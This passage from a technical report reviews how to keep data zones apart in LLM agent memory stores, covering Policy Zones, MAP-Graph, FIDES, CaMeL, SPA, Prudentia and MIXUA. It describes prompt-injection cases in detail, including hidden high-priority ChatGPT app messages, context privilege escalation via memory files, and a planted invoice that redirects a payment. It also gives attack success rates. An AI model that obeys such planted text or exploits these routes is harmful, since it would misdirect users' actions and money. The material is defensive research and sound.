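Meta first used one annotation scheme to describe both the data and all the rules that applied to it. When data under different requirements was combined, the annotations conflicted in ways engineers struggled to resolve. Meta now keeps the labels simple and the rules for each requirement separate, so changing one set of rules does not affect the others.

The early policy language was also expressive enough to describe most special cases directly, which left little need for reclassification, but engineers could not work out why it had blocked a flow. Meta replaced it with labels that have no hierarchy and moved the special cases into the reclassification process. This counts against the purpose trees of Byun and Li, at least in large organisations. A tree means less policy to write, but the person debugging a refusal has to trace permissions and prohibitions through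 its branches.

In the talk *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, Meta engineer Marsala (2025) describes two more approaches that looked sound but later needed redesign. One automatically passed policies from service to service through the whole system. The other checked every data store on the server side, at a single point that covered all callers. Waye (2025), in *Policy Zones*, another talk from Meta, lists label creep and managing reclassification in practice among the design challenges.

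The software firm should start with a small matrix and a few plain labels, and run it in logging mode for some weeks. During that time all flows still go through, but the log records which ones the rules would have blocked. If it lists many notes about code reviews going from CODE to CHAT, the firm can change the rules to allow them before enforcement interrupts anyone's work.

### When a model rewrites the data

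The SQL parser gives Policy Zones much of its precision. If a query lists employees' start dates, the parser can show that the pay column played no part in the result. No parser can show this when a model receives the full employee records and writes a paragraph about start dates. The model might mention a salary or hint at one by calling someone a senior hire.

Meta had a milder version of this problem with programs written in general-purpose languages. When it could not trace data through such a program, it went back to separate silos, which Policy Zones was meant to replace. For calls to language models, Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes recording the model version, the input and the output at the boundary of the service. These records do not show which part of the input led to which part of the output.

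A context store can still use most of the design, including controlled annotations, inheritance, signed tokens that tie a read to a later write, a logging mode and a separate process for reclassification. But it cannot reliably tell which sources influenced a paraphrase, so it must either treat every input as a source or estimate which ones had an influence.

Ouyang and Hou compare two ways to track trust. The simpler one counts every item that was in the context window as a parent of whatever the agent saves next. It needs no judgement, but a single irrelevant web page lowers the trust of the new memory. In the other, a second model scores each item's influence from 0 to 1, and only items above a threshold count as parents. If the firm runs an open model itself, it can take the scores from the model's attention weights, internal numbers that measure how strongly one piece of text affects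 the processing of another.

Scoring reduces label creep at the risk of losing a real connection, and the risk grows each time the agent rewrites its own notes. In one test, Ouyang and Hou assumed a score of 0.9 for the first rewriting, falling by 30% at every further step. The fifth step then scores

0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22.

A threshold of 0.3 would work for a single summary but would lose track of planted text by the fifth summary. If no item reaches the threshold, the default is to treat the new memory as trusted, although a cautious deployment can reverse this. For salaries, counting every input seems the better choice. The firm can limit the resulting label creep by giving the model fewer inputs, for example only a table of start dates that ordinary code has extracted.

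### Restrictions that survive a summary

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether inherited labels protect a memory that several agents share. MAP-Graph records which sources and earlier memories each new memory came from. When an agent saves a summary, the only permitted readers are those that all its sources have in common. If there are none, only the agent that wrote the summary may read it. Under that rule, the costing program could reopen its own result, which is more useful than locking everyone out and reveals nothing new to anyone.

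At retrieval, MAP-Graph first removes everything the agent may not read. It then ranks the rest by

score = relevance × path trust,

where path trust falls if a memory has a doubtful ancestor. An untrusted or poisoned ancestor multiplies it by 0.25 and a private one by 0.45, so a memory with both keeps about 11% of the path trust it would otherwise have. Because the permission check comes first, no degree of relevance can make up for a missing permission.

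The system makes a last check when an agent proposes an action. The minimum trust is 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for most other actions and 0.85 for risky ones, so the same memory can support an answer to a colleague but not a bank transfer. The system can allow the action, block it, redact it, verify the evidence again or ask the user.

The researchers ran 2,700 synthetic tasks set in offices, software teams and research groups. The second column below covers only attempted reads that the rules prohibited, and the third and fourth cover tasks designed to test private and poisoned memories.

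| System | Prohibited reads that succeeded | Private-data tasks that leaked | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory without checks | 100% | 20.9% | 30.9% | 88.8% |
| Labels on each item, no ancestry | 43.1% | 20.4% | 36.4% | 88.0% |
| MAP-Graph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.2% |
| MAP-Graph without its permission filter | 100% | 0% | 0.2% | 89.4% |

The system in the second row had much the same information about each item but checked only the item's own label, not its ancestry. It leaked about as often as the memory without checks, which is fairly strong evidence that checking ancestry accounted for the lower leak rate in these tasks.

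In the last row, agents ran without the permission filter and read everything they should not have, but none of it leaked because the check on actions caught it. Overall task success rose from 95.0% to 96.0%, so a tester who measured only final results would have chosen the version with no control over reading.

MAP-Graph still allowed 41 prohibited actions, all among the 450 tasks that tested risky actions. The trial was also easier than real use. The benchmark supplied correct labels for the original sources, the main run used one small model (Qwen2.5-7B) and was done only once, and each task started with fresh memory. The results support inheritance as a mechanism, but they do not show how well it works with wrong labels or years of accumulated summaries.

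Two of MAP-Graph's rules need care in a long-lived store. If none of a memory's sources has a list of readers, every agent on the task may read it, so forgetting to add a list can expose the memory to all of them. When someone withdraws access to a source, MAP-Graph immediately updates the memories made directly from it, but a summary of a summary may keep its old readers, and the system detects the withdrawn source only when it next calculates trust. A firm that revokes access to a salary should use the provenance record to find every item derived from it, directly or indirectly, and revoke access to those too.

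### Answers between yes and no

*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues against access control that can only allow or deny. In its example, two colleagues ask a company's assistant to summarise the same quarterly finance report. Alice is a senior manager preparing for a board meeting. Bob is a junior analyst who has a legitimate reason to ask but doesn't need client names or exact figures. Refusing Bob would withhold useful information, and giving him Alice's summary would reveal too much.

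They propose that the assistant adjust its answer by giving less detail, masking sensitive names and numbers, or paraphrasing, for example by turning a confidential strategy into a general remark about new markets. The argument is persuasive within its scope, and the payslip notice is a small example of it. If the matrix allowed only refusing or copying, the office manager would have to choose between no notices and full pay records in CHAT.

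The difficulty is who decides what information Bob gets. Li and colleagues want a separate reasoning engine to weigh the requester's role, their relationship to the assistant, the setting and the apparent intent, because the main model is open to manipulation and should not enforce its own restrictions. Their position paper reports no measurements, however, and experiments by Shim and colleagues suggest that separation alone may not be enough.

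Those experiments began with defences that leave the decision to the assistant's own model. With one such defence, a prompt that set strict steps for checking identity and consent, the assistant leaked 1.9–3.0% of sensitive items under the attacks the prompt had been developed to resist, but 43.8–75.6% under three new attacks. The new attacks disguised their requests for private information as something else, without using prompt injection, so the model never started the consent procedure.

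FlowSeal leaked 0–3.3% across all the tests. It also uses a model, but in a much narrower role. Ordinary code starts a check on every outgoing message to a recipient who is not already approved or blocked, regardless of how the assistant interprets its task. The checking model receives only the protected records and the proposed message, not the requester's story, and outputs one word, "safe" or "blocked". FlowSeal completed slightly fewer harmless tasks than the best of the other defences (72.4% against 75.9%). The tests excluded prompt injection, and data will still leak if the checking model wrongly judges a message safe.

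Judging by these results, the weak part of the reasoning engine is its use of intent and relationship, because Bob supplies much of the evidence for both. If the engine gives more detail to people with better reasons, people have an incentive to make up reasons, even if the engine runs separately from the assistant. Role is safer because the application can take it from the login session.

Graded release can work without that kind of judgement. The policy can set in advance which form each role receives, so that an analyst gets the overview and a senior manager gets the full summary. Code then removes client names and exact figures from the report's tables before the model writes Bob's version, so the model never receives those details and cannot reveal them. A separate checker may block the result but may not add detail. Under a similar rule in *SafeFlow* (2026), a model in a multi-agent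 system can point to evidence but cannot authorise a release on its own.

This works best for structured data. In free text, such as the office manager's notes on why employee 114 got a rise, sensitive facts can turn up in any sentence, and code can't reliably find them all. A model could paraphrase the notes, but the firm would then be relying on it to decide what is sensitive. For notes like these, the firm should block the flow or have the office manager write the shorter version.

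## Keeping zones apart once text reaches the model

The policy checker controls which items a task may load, but not how the model combines them afterwards. In the four-zone assistant, a chat task may load a payslip notice together with a passage from a stranger's web page, and an ordinary model does not enforce a boundary between the two.

An operating system can keep programs apart because it decides whether to deliver a message by checking the sender, the recipient and their permissions, without interpreting the contents. A model guarding a boundary has to read the text to judge it, and the text can change that judgement. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) argue in *Confused ChatGPT* that a model therefore cannot give the firm guarantees an operating system can.

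The wording of an instruction doesn't show whether it is legitimate. In *Position*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) examined all 45 injected tasks in two security benchmarks and, for each, found an ordinary situation in which a real user might request it. For example, an instruction to change the recipient of a recurring payment could come from a tenant with a new landlord or from a planted document. The only difference is the source of the instruction, which a shared context window does not reliably preserve.

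### Apps that share a conversation

ChatGPT can connect to apps from outside developers, and all the apps in a conversation share one context window with the user. Wang and colleagues counted 122 apps in December 2025 and 888 in May 2026. To test the boundary between apps, they built one for finding tourist attractions and another for booking hotels. Text from the attractions app later caused ChatGPT to search for hotels in Osaka, although the user was going to Tokyo. In another version of the test, ChatGPT called the hotel app without the user asking.

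Both attacks worked on all six ChatGPT models tested, the newest of which was GPT-5.5 Thinking, though one model needed different wording. The hotel app worked correctly throughout, so a user would probably blame it for the wrong city. Wang and colleagues' results show that the boundary is missing, but not how often anyone exploits it. They do not give success rates, and they never submitted their apps to OpenAI's review.

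Removing the function that the researchers used would not restore the boundary, because descriptions of an app's tools could influence the model too. The function lets an app post a message into the conversation, and 75 of the 888 apps used it, for example to ask for a summary of their results. It also had undocumented settings that gave a message the highest priority and hid it from the user. The researchers found no outside app using these settings, and they reported the settings to OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI ruled the report out of scope for its bug bounty programme, and the settings still worked in May.

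### Agents that promote text to a higher priority

The harness, which is the software around the model, gives each message in the context window a role, such as system, user or tool. Developers train models to favour higher-ranked roles when instructions conflict. Roles are the closest thing current models have to zone labels.

In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied 12 harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. They confirmed 282 sources of text that the harnesses load into the context window, such as memory files, settings and folder names. Of these, 183 enter with the system role, which ranks highest. Harnesses also assign different roles to the same kind of file. For example, a project's instruction file enters as user text in Codex and Claude Code but as system text in OpenClaw.

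Suppose an agent reads a web page and saves part of it in a memory file. The page entered the context window as a low-priority tool result, but in the next session the harness may load the memory file with system priority. Li and colleagues call this context privilege escalation. Text can also gain a wider scope, for instance when it moves from one session into a file that the agent loads for every project.

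The researchers found 1,761 possible paths of these kinds, including some in every harness. They tested each by planting a harmless instruction in the lower source. With GPT-5.5, the instruction reached the higher source on 1,315 paths and also changed the agent's later behaviour on 1,034. Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 followed the instruction on 31 of 51 paths. These figures count routes through the software, not successful attacks in ordinary use. The tests also began with the instruction already in a place the agent would read.

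A zoned store can close many of these routes if the harness takes an item's role from its label instead of from the file that holds it. But many vendors don't disclose what their harnesses load. Li and colleagues recommend that vendors publish a list of every source with its role and scope. The developers of Codex and Gemini CLI have released new versions to reduce the problem.

### How often models follow planted instructions

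Leading models have become better at ignoring planted instructions. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. In coding tests, attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card. Attacks typed directly into a chat rarely succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes higher success rates for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. Both companies have since released newer models.

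Results for the older Claude Opus 4.6 varied greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reports that it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Repeated attempts are a concern for a context store because each task that loads planted text gives the attack another chance to succeed.

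These rates measure only how often a model obeyed planted instructions. A model that ignored all of them could still repeat a false claim from a web page or mention a salary in a message about something else. The firm therefore needs a way to separate zones that doesn't depend entirely on the model's resistance to such instructions.

### Marking zones in the prompt

The simplest option is to put markers around each zone's text and tell the model how to treat it. For example, the application could mark web passages as outside material that may supply facts but not instructions. This takes almost no effort and works with any model. The markers can also help the model avoid accidental errors.

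The model can still ignore the markers. Roles, a stronger form of marking backed by training, did not protect the six ChatGPT models. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that tested a combination of two methods for training models to separate instructions by source or from data. The study's attacks succeeded every time against this combination and bypassed 12 other defences with similar ease. Markers can supplement an enforced boundary but are a poor replacement for one.

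### A separate model call for each zone

The application can keep text from different zones out of the same window by giving each zone its own model call. Suppose a coding task depends on whether a new version of a library fixes a bug. One call reads the web page and returns "yes" or "no". The call that edits the firm's code receives only this answer, so instructions on the page cannot reach it.

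The protection depends on the form of the answer. Wang and colleagues describe an ideal version of ChatGPT in which each app has its own context, but they acknowledge that the main model would still have to read whatever the apps returned. If a hotel app can reply in free text, it can add that the user wants all future trips to be to Osaka.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks answers by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, a choice from k options at most log₂ k bits, and free text has no fixed limit. Ordinary code can force the model's output into the chosen form, but the answer may still be wrong because a planted page can mislead the model call that reads it.

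A series of small answers can also reveal protected information. If a developer could ask yes-or-no questions about employee 114's salary, 13 would be enough to find any whole-euro amount below €8,192, because 2¹³ = 8,192. The policy checker should therefore limit the number of questions as well as the form of each answer.

### A label for the whole window

Many tasks need more than a few short answers. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, lets one model plan the work and call tools, but gives its context window a label that combines the labels of everything in it. Before each tool call, the policy checker applies rules such as these:

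- A consequential action, such as a bank transfer, requires a trusted window.
- A message may carry information only if all its recipients may read that information.

If the window contains a stranger's email, the checker will refuse any transfer the model proposes. With these rules alone, one untrusted email would block every later transfer in the task. FIDES therefore keeps restrictive text out of the window where it can, by storing the text in a variable and giving the planning model only the variable's name.

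For example, a user might ask for a summary of three emails and want it sent to a colleague:

1. The planner calls the email tool, and code stores the emails in a variable.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to summarise that variable. Code stores the summary in a second variable.
3. The planner calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and the second variable.

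The planner does not read the emails, so its window stays trusted. A planted email could distort the summary, but it could not change the recipient or trigger another tool. If the next step depends on an email's contents, the planner can request a yes-or-no answer or open the variable. Opening the variable makes the window untrusted for the rest of the task.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. Against a basic agent running GPT-4o without checks, planted instructions succeeded 152 times. With checks, none succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES, once the researchers had removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The checks had a cost even when nobody attacked:

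| Tasks completed | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Variables recovered some of the lost tasks in every area except travel. Many travel tools could run on untrusted text anyway, and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. OpenAI's o1 model used them better and completed 68% of the travel tasks.

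The security result depended on the researchers marking as untrusted every field that the benchmark attacks. A firm has to decide which fields to distrust without knowing where an attack will come from. FIDES also provides a weaker guarantee than noninterference, because someone who can see which tools the agent calls may learn something about the secret data behind those calls.

### Planning without seeing the data

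CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates planning from outside data more strictly. As *SPA* describes it, one model turns the user's request into a program before any tool runs. A quarantined model interprets the outside text but cannot change the program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool's policy uses that record.

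Planted text cannot add a step to such a program, but the program is less flexible. According to Kolluri and colleagues, a CaMeL plan cannot depend on the results that tools return, whereas FIDES can open a variable and use its contents to select the next step. A request to complete whatever is on today's to-do list fits FIDES better, because nobody can write the full plan before reading the list.

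A fixed plan can also carry a harmful value. If the plan is to pay the account named on an invoice, an attacker can redirect the payment by changing the account number. CaMeL can block this with a policy that accepts account numbers only from trusted sources, but someone has to write that policy correctly for the payment tool. *SPA* instead applies one general rule to all tools.

### How SPA plans with stored items

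*SPA* extends planning without data to a store that persists between requests. Each stored item has a description, a value and a label, which the system keeps apart. The planner receives only the descriptions. A request goes through five steps:

1. The planner receives the request, the session's earlier requests, the list of tools and the descriptions of stored items.
2. In a single call, it writes a complete plan in a small language. The plan can retrieve an item, call a tool, question a quarantined model, display a result, choose between two branches or repeat steps for each entry in a list.
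3. Code checks the form of the plan and follows the labels through it.
4. If the plan passes, code runs it exactly as written.
5. The store saves each new result with its description and label.

The check in step 3 combines the ideas of Bell–LaPadula and Biba. In simplified notation, step s may call tool f only if

C(s) ≤ C_max(f) and I(s) ≥ I_min(f).

C(s) is the highest confidentiality level of anything step s depends on, and I(s) is the lowest trustworthiness level. C_max(f) is the highest confidentiality level that tool f may receive, and I_min(f) is the lowest trustworthiness level it accepts.

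A step can depend on information that is not in its inputs. Suppose a plan emails a supplier only if an invoice contains the word "urgent". Even if the email has fixed wording, whoever wrote the invoice can decide whether the assistant sends it. *SPA* therefore gives every step inside a branch or loop the restrictions of the information that controls that branch or loop.

If a plan fails the check, the request ends. The planner receives no explanation and cannot try again, because repeated attempts would let it adjust an unsafe plan until the checker accepted it. The system is more lenient with output displayed to the user, blanking out only the forbidden part.

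### The Acme invoice

On Monday, a user asks the assistant to fetch an invoice from Acme and save the details. An attacker has added their own bank account and a hidden instruction to the invoice. On Tuesday, the user asks the assistant to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday".

After Monday's request, the stored item could look like this:

| Part | Contents | Who or what uses it |
|---|---|---|
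| Description | Payment details from the Acme invoice, with fields for supplier, amount and account; saved during Monday's request | The planner |
| Value | The supplier's name, the amount, the attacker's account and the hidden instruction | The program that runs an approved plan |
| Label | Confidential to the firm; untrusted | The policy checker |

The Monday planner wrote its plan before the invoice arrived, so the hidden instruction could not affect it. The Tuesday planner uses the description to identify the item the user means, without reading the invoice, and writes a plan to retrieve it and pass the account and amount to the payment tool.

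The account number is still dangerous, because the user did ask to pay the invoice. When the checker traces the plan, the retrieved details keep their "untrusted" label. The payment tool requires trusted inputs, so the checker rejects the plan before any step runs.

It would also reject a genuine Acme invoice, because the label records only that the details came from outside the firm, not whether the account number is correct.

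### What the tests of SPA found

Siu and colleagues point out that benchmarks that reset between tasks cannot detect failures across sessions. Their example is a legal assistant that learns a sealed witness's identity on Monday and reveals it to a different case team on Friday. *SPA* therefore comes with AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five requests, so that later requests need results from earlier ones.

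All the tests used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. The table compares *SPA* with and without the label check, which is listed there as information flow control. The planner wrote its plan in advance in every case.

| Benchmark | Flow control | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
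| AgentDojo-MQ | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

On AgentDojo, only four of 949 attacks succeeded even without flow control. All four involved the same banking task and led to three unauthorised transfers and a changed password. Flow control stopped these attacks but reduced the share of completed tasks by 24 percentage points. That reduction may be acceptable for a payroll task, where one false transfer could cost a month's wages, but it is harder to justify for casual chat.

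The 0.2% on AgentDojo-MQ amounts to about two attacks. The benchmark counted two travel runs as successful attacks although *SPA* had rejected their plans, so the true number may well be zero.

The tests provide less evidence about attacks that lie dormant in the store, because the planted instructions came from the original benchmark, whose designers did not intend them to work this way. When the researchers turned flow control off and let the planner read stored values, the attack success rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%. They also did not run GPT-5.4-nano as an ordinary agent, so it is unclear how many of the attacks would have failed without any protection.

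Planning from descriptions worked well. When an earlier request had stored the result that a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time without flow control and 89.9% with it. Counting cases where the earlier request stored nothing as failures lowers these rates to 80.1% and 73.4%. Hiding the values from the planner made little difference to overall usefulness. Without flow control, the assistant completed 62.5% of tasks when the planner saw only descriptions and 65.9% when it could also read the values.

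### Why integrity checks block honest work

Without flow control, about 81% of the AgentDojo trials got as far as running a plan. With it, about 37% did, and the label check stopped about 53%, usually because the plan passed an untrusted tool result to a tool that required more trustworthy input.

Many useful tasks, such as paying a bill, answering an email or adding a meeting from an invitation, require an assistant to act on information from outside. Confidentiality rules probably interfere less with these tasks, since the information often goes back to the user or to someone already entitled to it. Integrity rules depend on whether the source is trustworthy, and a cautious system would usually treat an email or an invoice as untrusted.

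The system tested in *SPA* makes the problem worse by giving each result a single label, so one doubtful field makes the whole result untrusted. It also has no way to endorse a field after somebody has checked it. *SPA* suggests labelling individual fields, setting separate requirements for each input to a tool, and allowing endorsement after an explicit check.

FIDES can already set separate requirements for some inputs, such as requiring a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in the body. A payment tool could similarly take Acme's account number from the firm's own supplier list and only the amount from the invoice. An attacker could then inflate the bill but not redirect the money, and the firm could require approval for payments above a certain amount.

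### Whether descriptions can carry planted text

In *SPA*, text inside a document cannot get into the document's description, because the planner writes the description as part of its plan, before any tool fetches the document. The description therefore records what the planner expected to receive. If an attacker replaces the Acme invoice with something else, the item will still be described as an Acme invoice.

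Planted text can also reach the planner through the user's request, which *SPA* treats as trusted and shows to later planners. If the assistant accepted the prefilled Relecloud prompt as the user's request, later planners in the session would receive it too, even though they never read stored values.

In the main version of *SPA*, the planner reads the names and descriptions of all installed tools, so a malicious tool could also influence a plan and the descriptions the planner writes in it. An alternative version hides the installed tools and gives the planner invented ones, which the system later matches to real tools. This matching failed in about three-quarters of trials, and the assistant completed only 14.1% of AgentDojo tasks even without flow control.

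A designer could also accidentally reopen the boundary by having a model read each stored item and write a more informative description. An attacker could then influence the description through the item. Descriptions can leak secrets, as link titles can, so in a store with several users the policy checker should apply read rules to them too.

### Planning with the rules in view

In FIDES and similar systems, the planner does not receive the rules that the checker applies. It may therefore open an untrusted email unnecessarily and lose the ability to send a message. Kolluri and colleagues reduce this problem with Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner receives the policy for each tool and the current label of its own window. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why the contents are needed and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards.

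Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse an item. Suppose an email contains a to-do list of ten tasks that each require a consequential action. If the planner opens the email as untrusted text, the user has to approve ten separate calls. Endorsing the email first keeps the window trusted, so the planner can carry out all ten tasks after one decision by the user.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to flow control. These tests had protected agents work without human help, but compared them with unprotected agents that, in practice, would often stop to ask for approval. The researchers instead measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent completed without needing any approval. The results for OpenAI's o3-mini were:

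| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with flow control | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals (19.2 against 36.8). Much of the reduction came from not opening untrusted text unnecessarily. The checker's rules stayed the same, so a planner that misapplied them could waste the user's time but not override a refusal.

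Prudentia did even better on WASP, a benchmark of simulated websites. It needed no approvals, and no attacks succeeded. However, the tasks were to post a comment or vote for a post, and neither required the planner to read what strangers had written.

The approval figures are based on the assumption that people decide correctly each time. Endorsing an email is a much broader decision than approving one call, since a planted eleventh task would become trusted along with the other ten. Someone approving calls one by one could notice it, though they may have stopped reading by then. For the Acme payment, the assistant could ask the office manager to endorse only the account number, shown next to the one on file.

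## What isolation costs and what shared memory gains

A boundary can cause failures even when every check works as intended. Flow control lowered *SPA*'s task completion rate by 24 percentage points, and MemClaw's search missed 14.3% of the items its testers were entitled to find. Suppose a developer mentions in chat that one customer still depends on an old version of a library. The next day, a coding task upgrades the library because it cannot read CHAT, and the customer's software breaks.

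### What to count

Separation and sharing fail in different ways, and a firm can count each kind of failure.

| Caused by | Failure | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Repeated work | A second agent looks up what the first has already found | Lookups per request |
| Separation | Missed fact | A coding task doesn't know about the old library | Share of answers that lack a fact the requester was entitled to |
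| Separation | False refusal | The assistant refuses to show the office manager a payroll record | Share of legitimate requests refused |
| Sharing | Disclosure | A developer receives a colleague's private remark | Share of forbidden requests that reveal a protected fact |
| Sharing | Contamination | One customer's rounding rule ends up in another customer's software | Share of answers that rely on information from the wrong place |

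Label creep adds to the missed facts and refusals because it restricts access to items that nobody meant to restrict. Most studies measure only some of these failures, so a study that reports a large reduction in lookups may not have measured disclosures.

### Sharing between users

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, built a store for several users and several agents. It has a private tier, whose items return only to the user they came from, and a shared tier. Two graphs hold the permissions. One links each user to the agents that user may call, and the other links each agent to the resources it may use, such as a database. Every item records the agents and resources that contributed to it. An agent a working for user u at time t may use a shared item m only if

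A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t).

A(m) is the set of agents that helped create the item, and A(u, t) is the set that the user may call now. R(m) is the set of resources used to create the item, and R(a, t) is the set that the agent may use now. If the software firm used this rule, a developer could not receive a summary that a payroll agent had made from wage records. The rule uses current permissions, so withdrawing a permission also blocks access to older items that depended on it.

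In one of the researchers' examples, a user asked how humidity changes the colour of irradiated wood during heat treatment. The system saved the answer, and another user's agent later retrieved it for a question about moisture in insulating paper. Both users had access to the analytical chemistry agent that produced the answer.

To measure the benefit of shared memory, the researchers gave five users unrestricted access to six agents, each with its own collection of news articles. When half of the questions were common to all users, shared memory reduced lookups by up to 61% compared with isolated memory. Accuracy averaged above 90% and was slightly lower with isolated memory. Shared memory therefore helped mostly by reducing repeated work, and it should help less at a firm whose staff rarely ask related questions.

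A second test changed the permissions over time. Five users asked 100 science questions at each of nine stages, while the number of links between users and agents rose from 5 to 25 and then fell again. These are five of the stages:

| Links between users and agents | Accuracy | Lookups per question |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 0.46 |
| 15 | 54% | 0.60 |
| 25 | 61% | 0.48 |
| 15 | 47% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 37% | 0.06 |

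Removing 20 of the 25 links lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points. Much of that drop probably came from losing the agents and their documents rather than other users' memories. Lookups fell to almost zero by the end, but the researchers repeated the same 100 questions at every stage, which makes memory look more useful than it would be with new questions.

The evidence on privacy is thinner. Rezazadeh and colleagues show that users' questions reached only the agents and resources they had permission to use, but they did not search the answers for protected facts. The rule also doesn't depend on what the first user said. If the office manager mentions a colleague's illness to an agent that developers may also call, both of the rule's conditions can hold. The remaining safeguard is GPT-4o, which is instructed to remove personal details before it writes to the shared tier. The researchers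 did not measure how often it fails.

### Sharing between one person's agents

Sharing can also stay within one user's account. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (Lum and Zhang, 2026) tested this with three agents. One learns the user's lasting preferences, another learns about current work, and the third, an assistant, answers questions. A central program, called the kernel, selects memories and adds them to the assistant's prompt, so the assistant never searches the store. An agent's memory can reach another agent only if it is labeled "shared", and the kernel treats a memory with a missing or malformed label as private.

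The researchers asked deliberately vague questions, such as "What should I focus on next?", and had GPT-5.4 score the answers from 1 to 5. With GPT-4o as the assistant, the score for using the user's profile was 1.05 with private memory and 4.69 with shared memory. The low score was almost inevitable, because the other two agents held all the facts and could not pass any to the assistant. Total isolation is likely to do more harm to an agent that depends on others in this way than a boundary would do between two mostly self-sufficient zones.

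Putting the entire profile and all the task notes into the prompt scored 4.61, about the same as shared memory, but took 19.2 seconds per answer instead of 7.5. Ordinary document search scored only 1.84 because the vague questions resembled the notes about current work more than the profile, so the search kept leaving the profile out. An application can miss a fact even when no access rule blocks it, and opening a boundary will not help if retrieval is the problem.

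Timing can cause the same failure. If the assistant searches before another agent's memory has finished saving, the fact will be missing. The kernel therefore waits up to five seconds for pending writes about that user, then answers with whatever it has.

In 450 trials with private memory, the assistant never received another agent's memories. In 450 trials with sharing, none of the 1,798 retrieved memories belonged to the one type that stayed private. Lum and Zhang did not test mixed settings or attacks. They warn that if a malicious agent could make the kernel misidentify the user, the kernel would correctly apply the rules to the wrong person's memories.

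### Four scopes instead of two

*Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) compares isolated memory, a common pool and an intermediate design called MIXUA. MIXUA gives each lesson one of four scopes: one user with one agent, one user with any agent, all users of one agent, or everyone. For example, a user's preferred date format can follow that user between agents, while a newly discovered bug in a public library can be shared with everyone.

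Before saving anything, MIXUA divides the record of a task into a reusable part and a protected part, and a separate model call writes lessons from each part. A lesson from the protected part can go only into its owner's memory. Each lesson's label depends on which part it came from, and the model call that writes the lesson cannot change that label.

Five simulated users worked with seven agents, including Claude Code with Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6, on programming and spreadsheet tasks over three rounds. The table shows the increase in pass rate over agents with no memory, in percentage points, for the last two rounds. The middle column covers tasks that only a different user with a different agent had tried before.

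| Memory | Gain on all tasks | Gain on tasks tried only by others | User's preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private to each user and agent | 4.3 | 1.6 | 80% |
| One store for everyone | 11.5 | 8.9 | 11% |
| Four scopes, with regular review | 16.3 | 13.9 | 89% |

Agents with private memory missed most of the benefit of other people's experience. Agents with a common store got much of that benefit but followed users' preferences no better than agents with no memory. Agents with four memory scopes did better than both groups on both measures. Their advantage did not depend on having seen the same task before. In a longer test with randomly assigned tasks, MIXUA gained 10.1 points on tasks that nobody had attempted, compared with 5.5 for the common store.

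To test for disclosure, the researchers planted private facts in the agents' working folders, for example in a half-completed loan application. Agents using MIXUA opened a planted file in 11–26% of attempts, but at most 0.02% of about 18,000 probes per version found a planted fact in memory that other users could read. This is good evidence for separating protected material before a model writes the shared lesson, although the users were simulated.

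Including the cost of writing the extra memory, MIXUA with review cost about 11 times as much per task as an agent without memory. A version with a different writer cost about four times as much and gained 14.0 points. Wang and colleagues also note that an item's audience is either one user or everyone, so MIXUA has no suitable place for a secret that belongs to a team. The software firm's CODE zone provides such a place.

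### Contamination without an attacker

Shared memory can go wrong even when everyone is honest. Lum and Zhang cite *No Attacker Needed*, by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), for the finding that ordinary interactions alone can cause leakage between users. The rounding rule in the table above would be an example. A developer tells the assistant to round overtime to the nearest quarter-hour, intending this for only one customer, but the assistant saves it as a general rule. During another developer's task, the assistant then applies the rule to a customer whose contract requires exact minutes. A scan for planted instructions would find nothing, because the first developer's instruction was legitimate.

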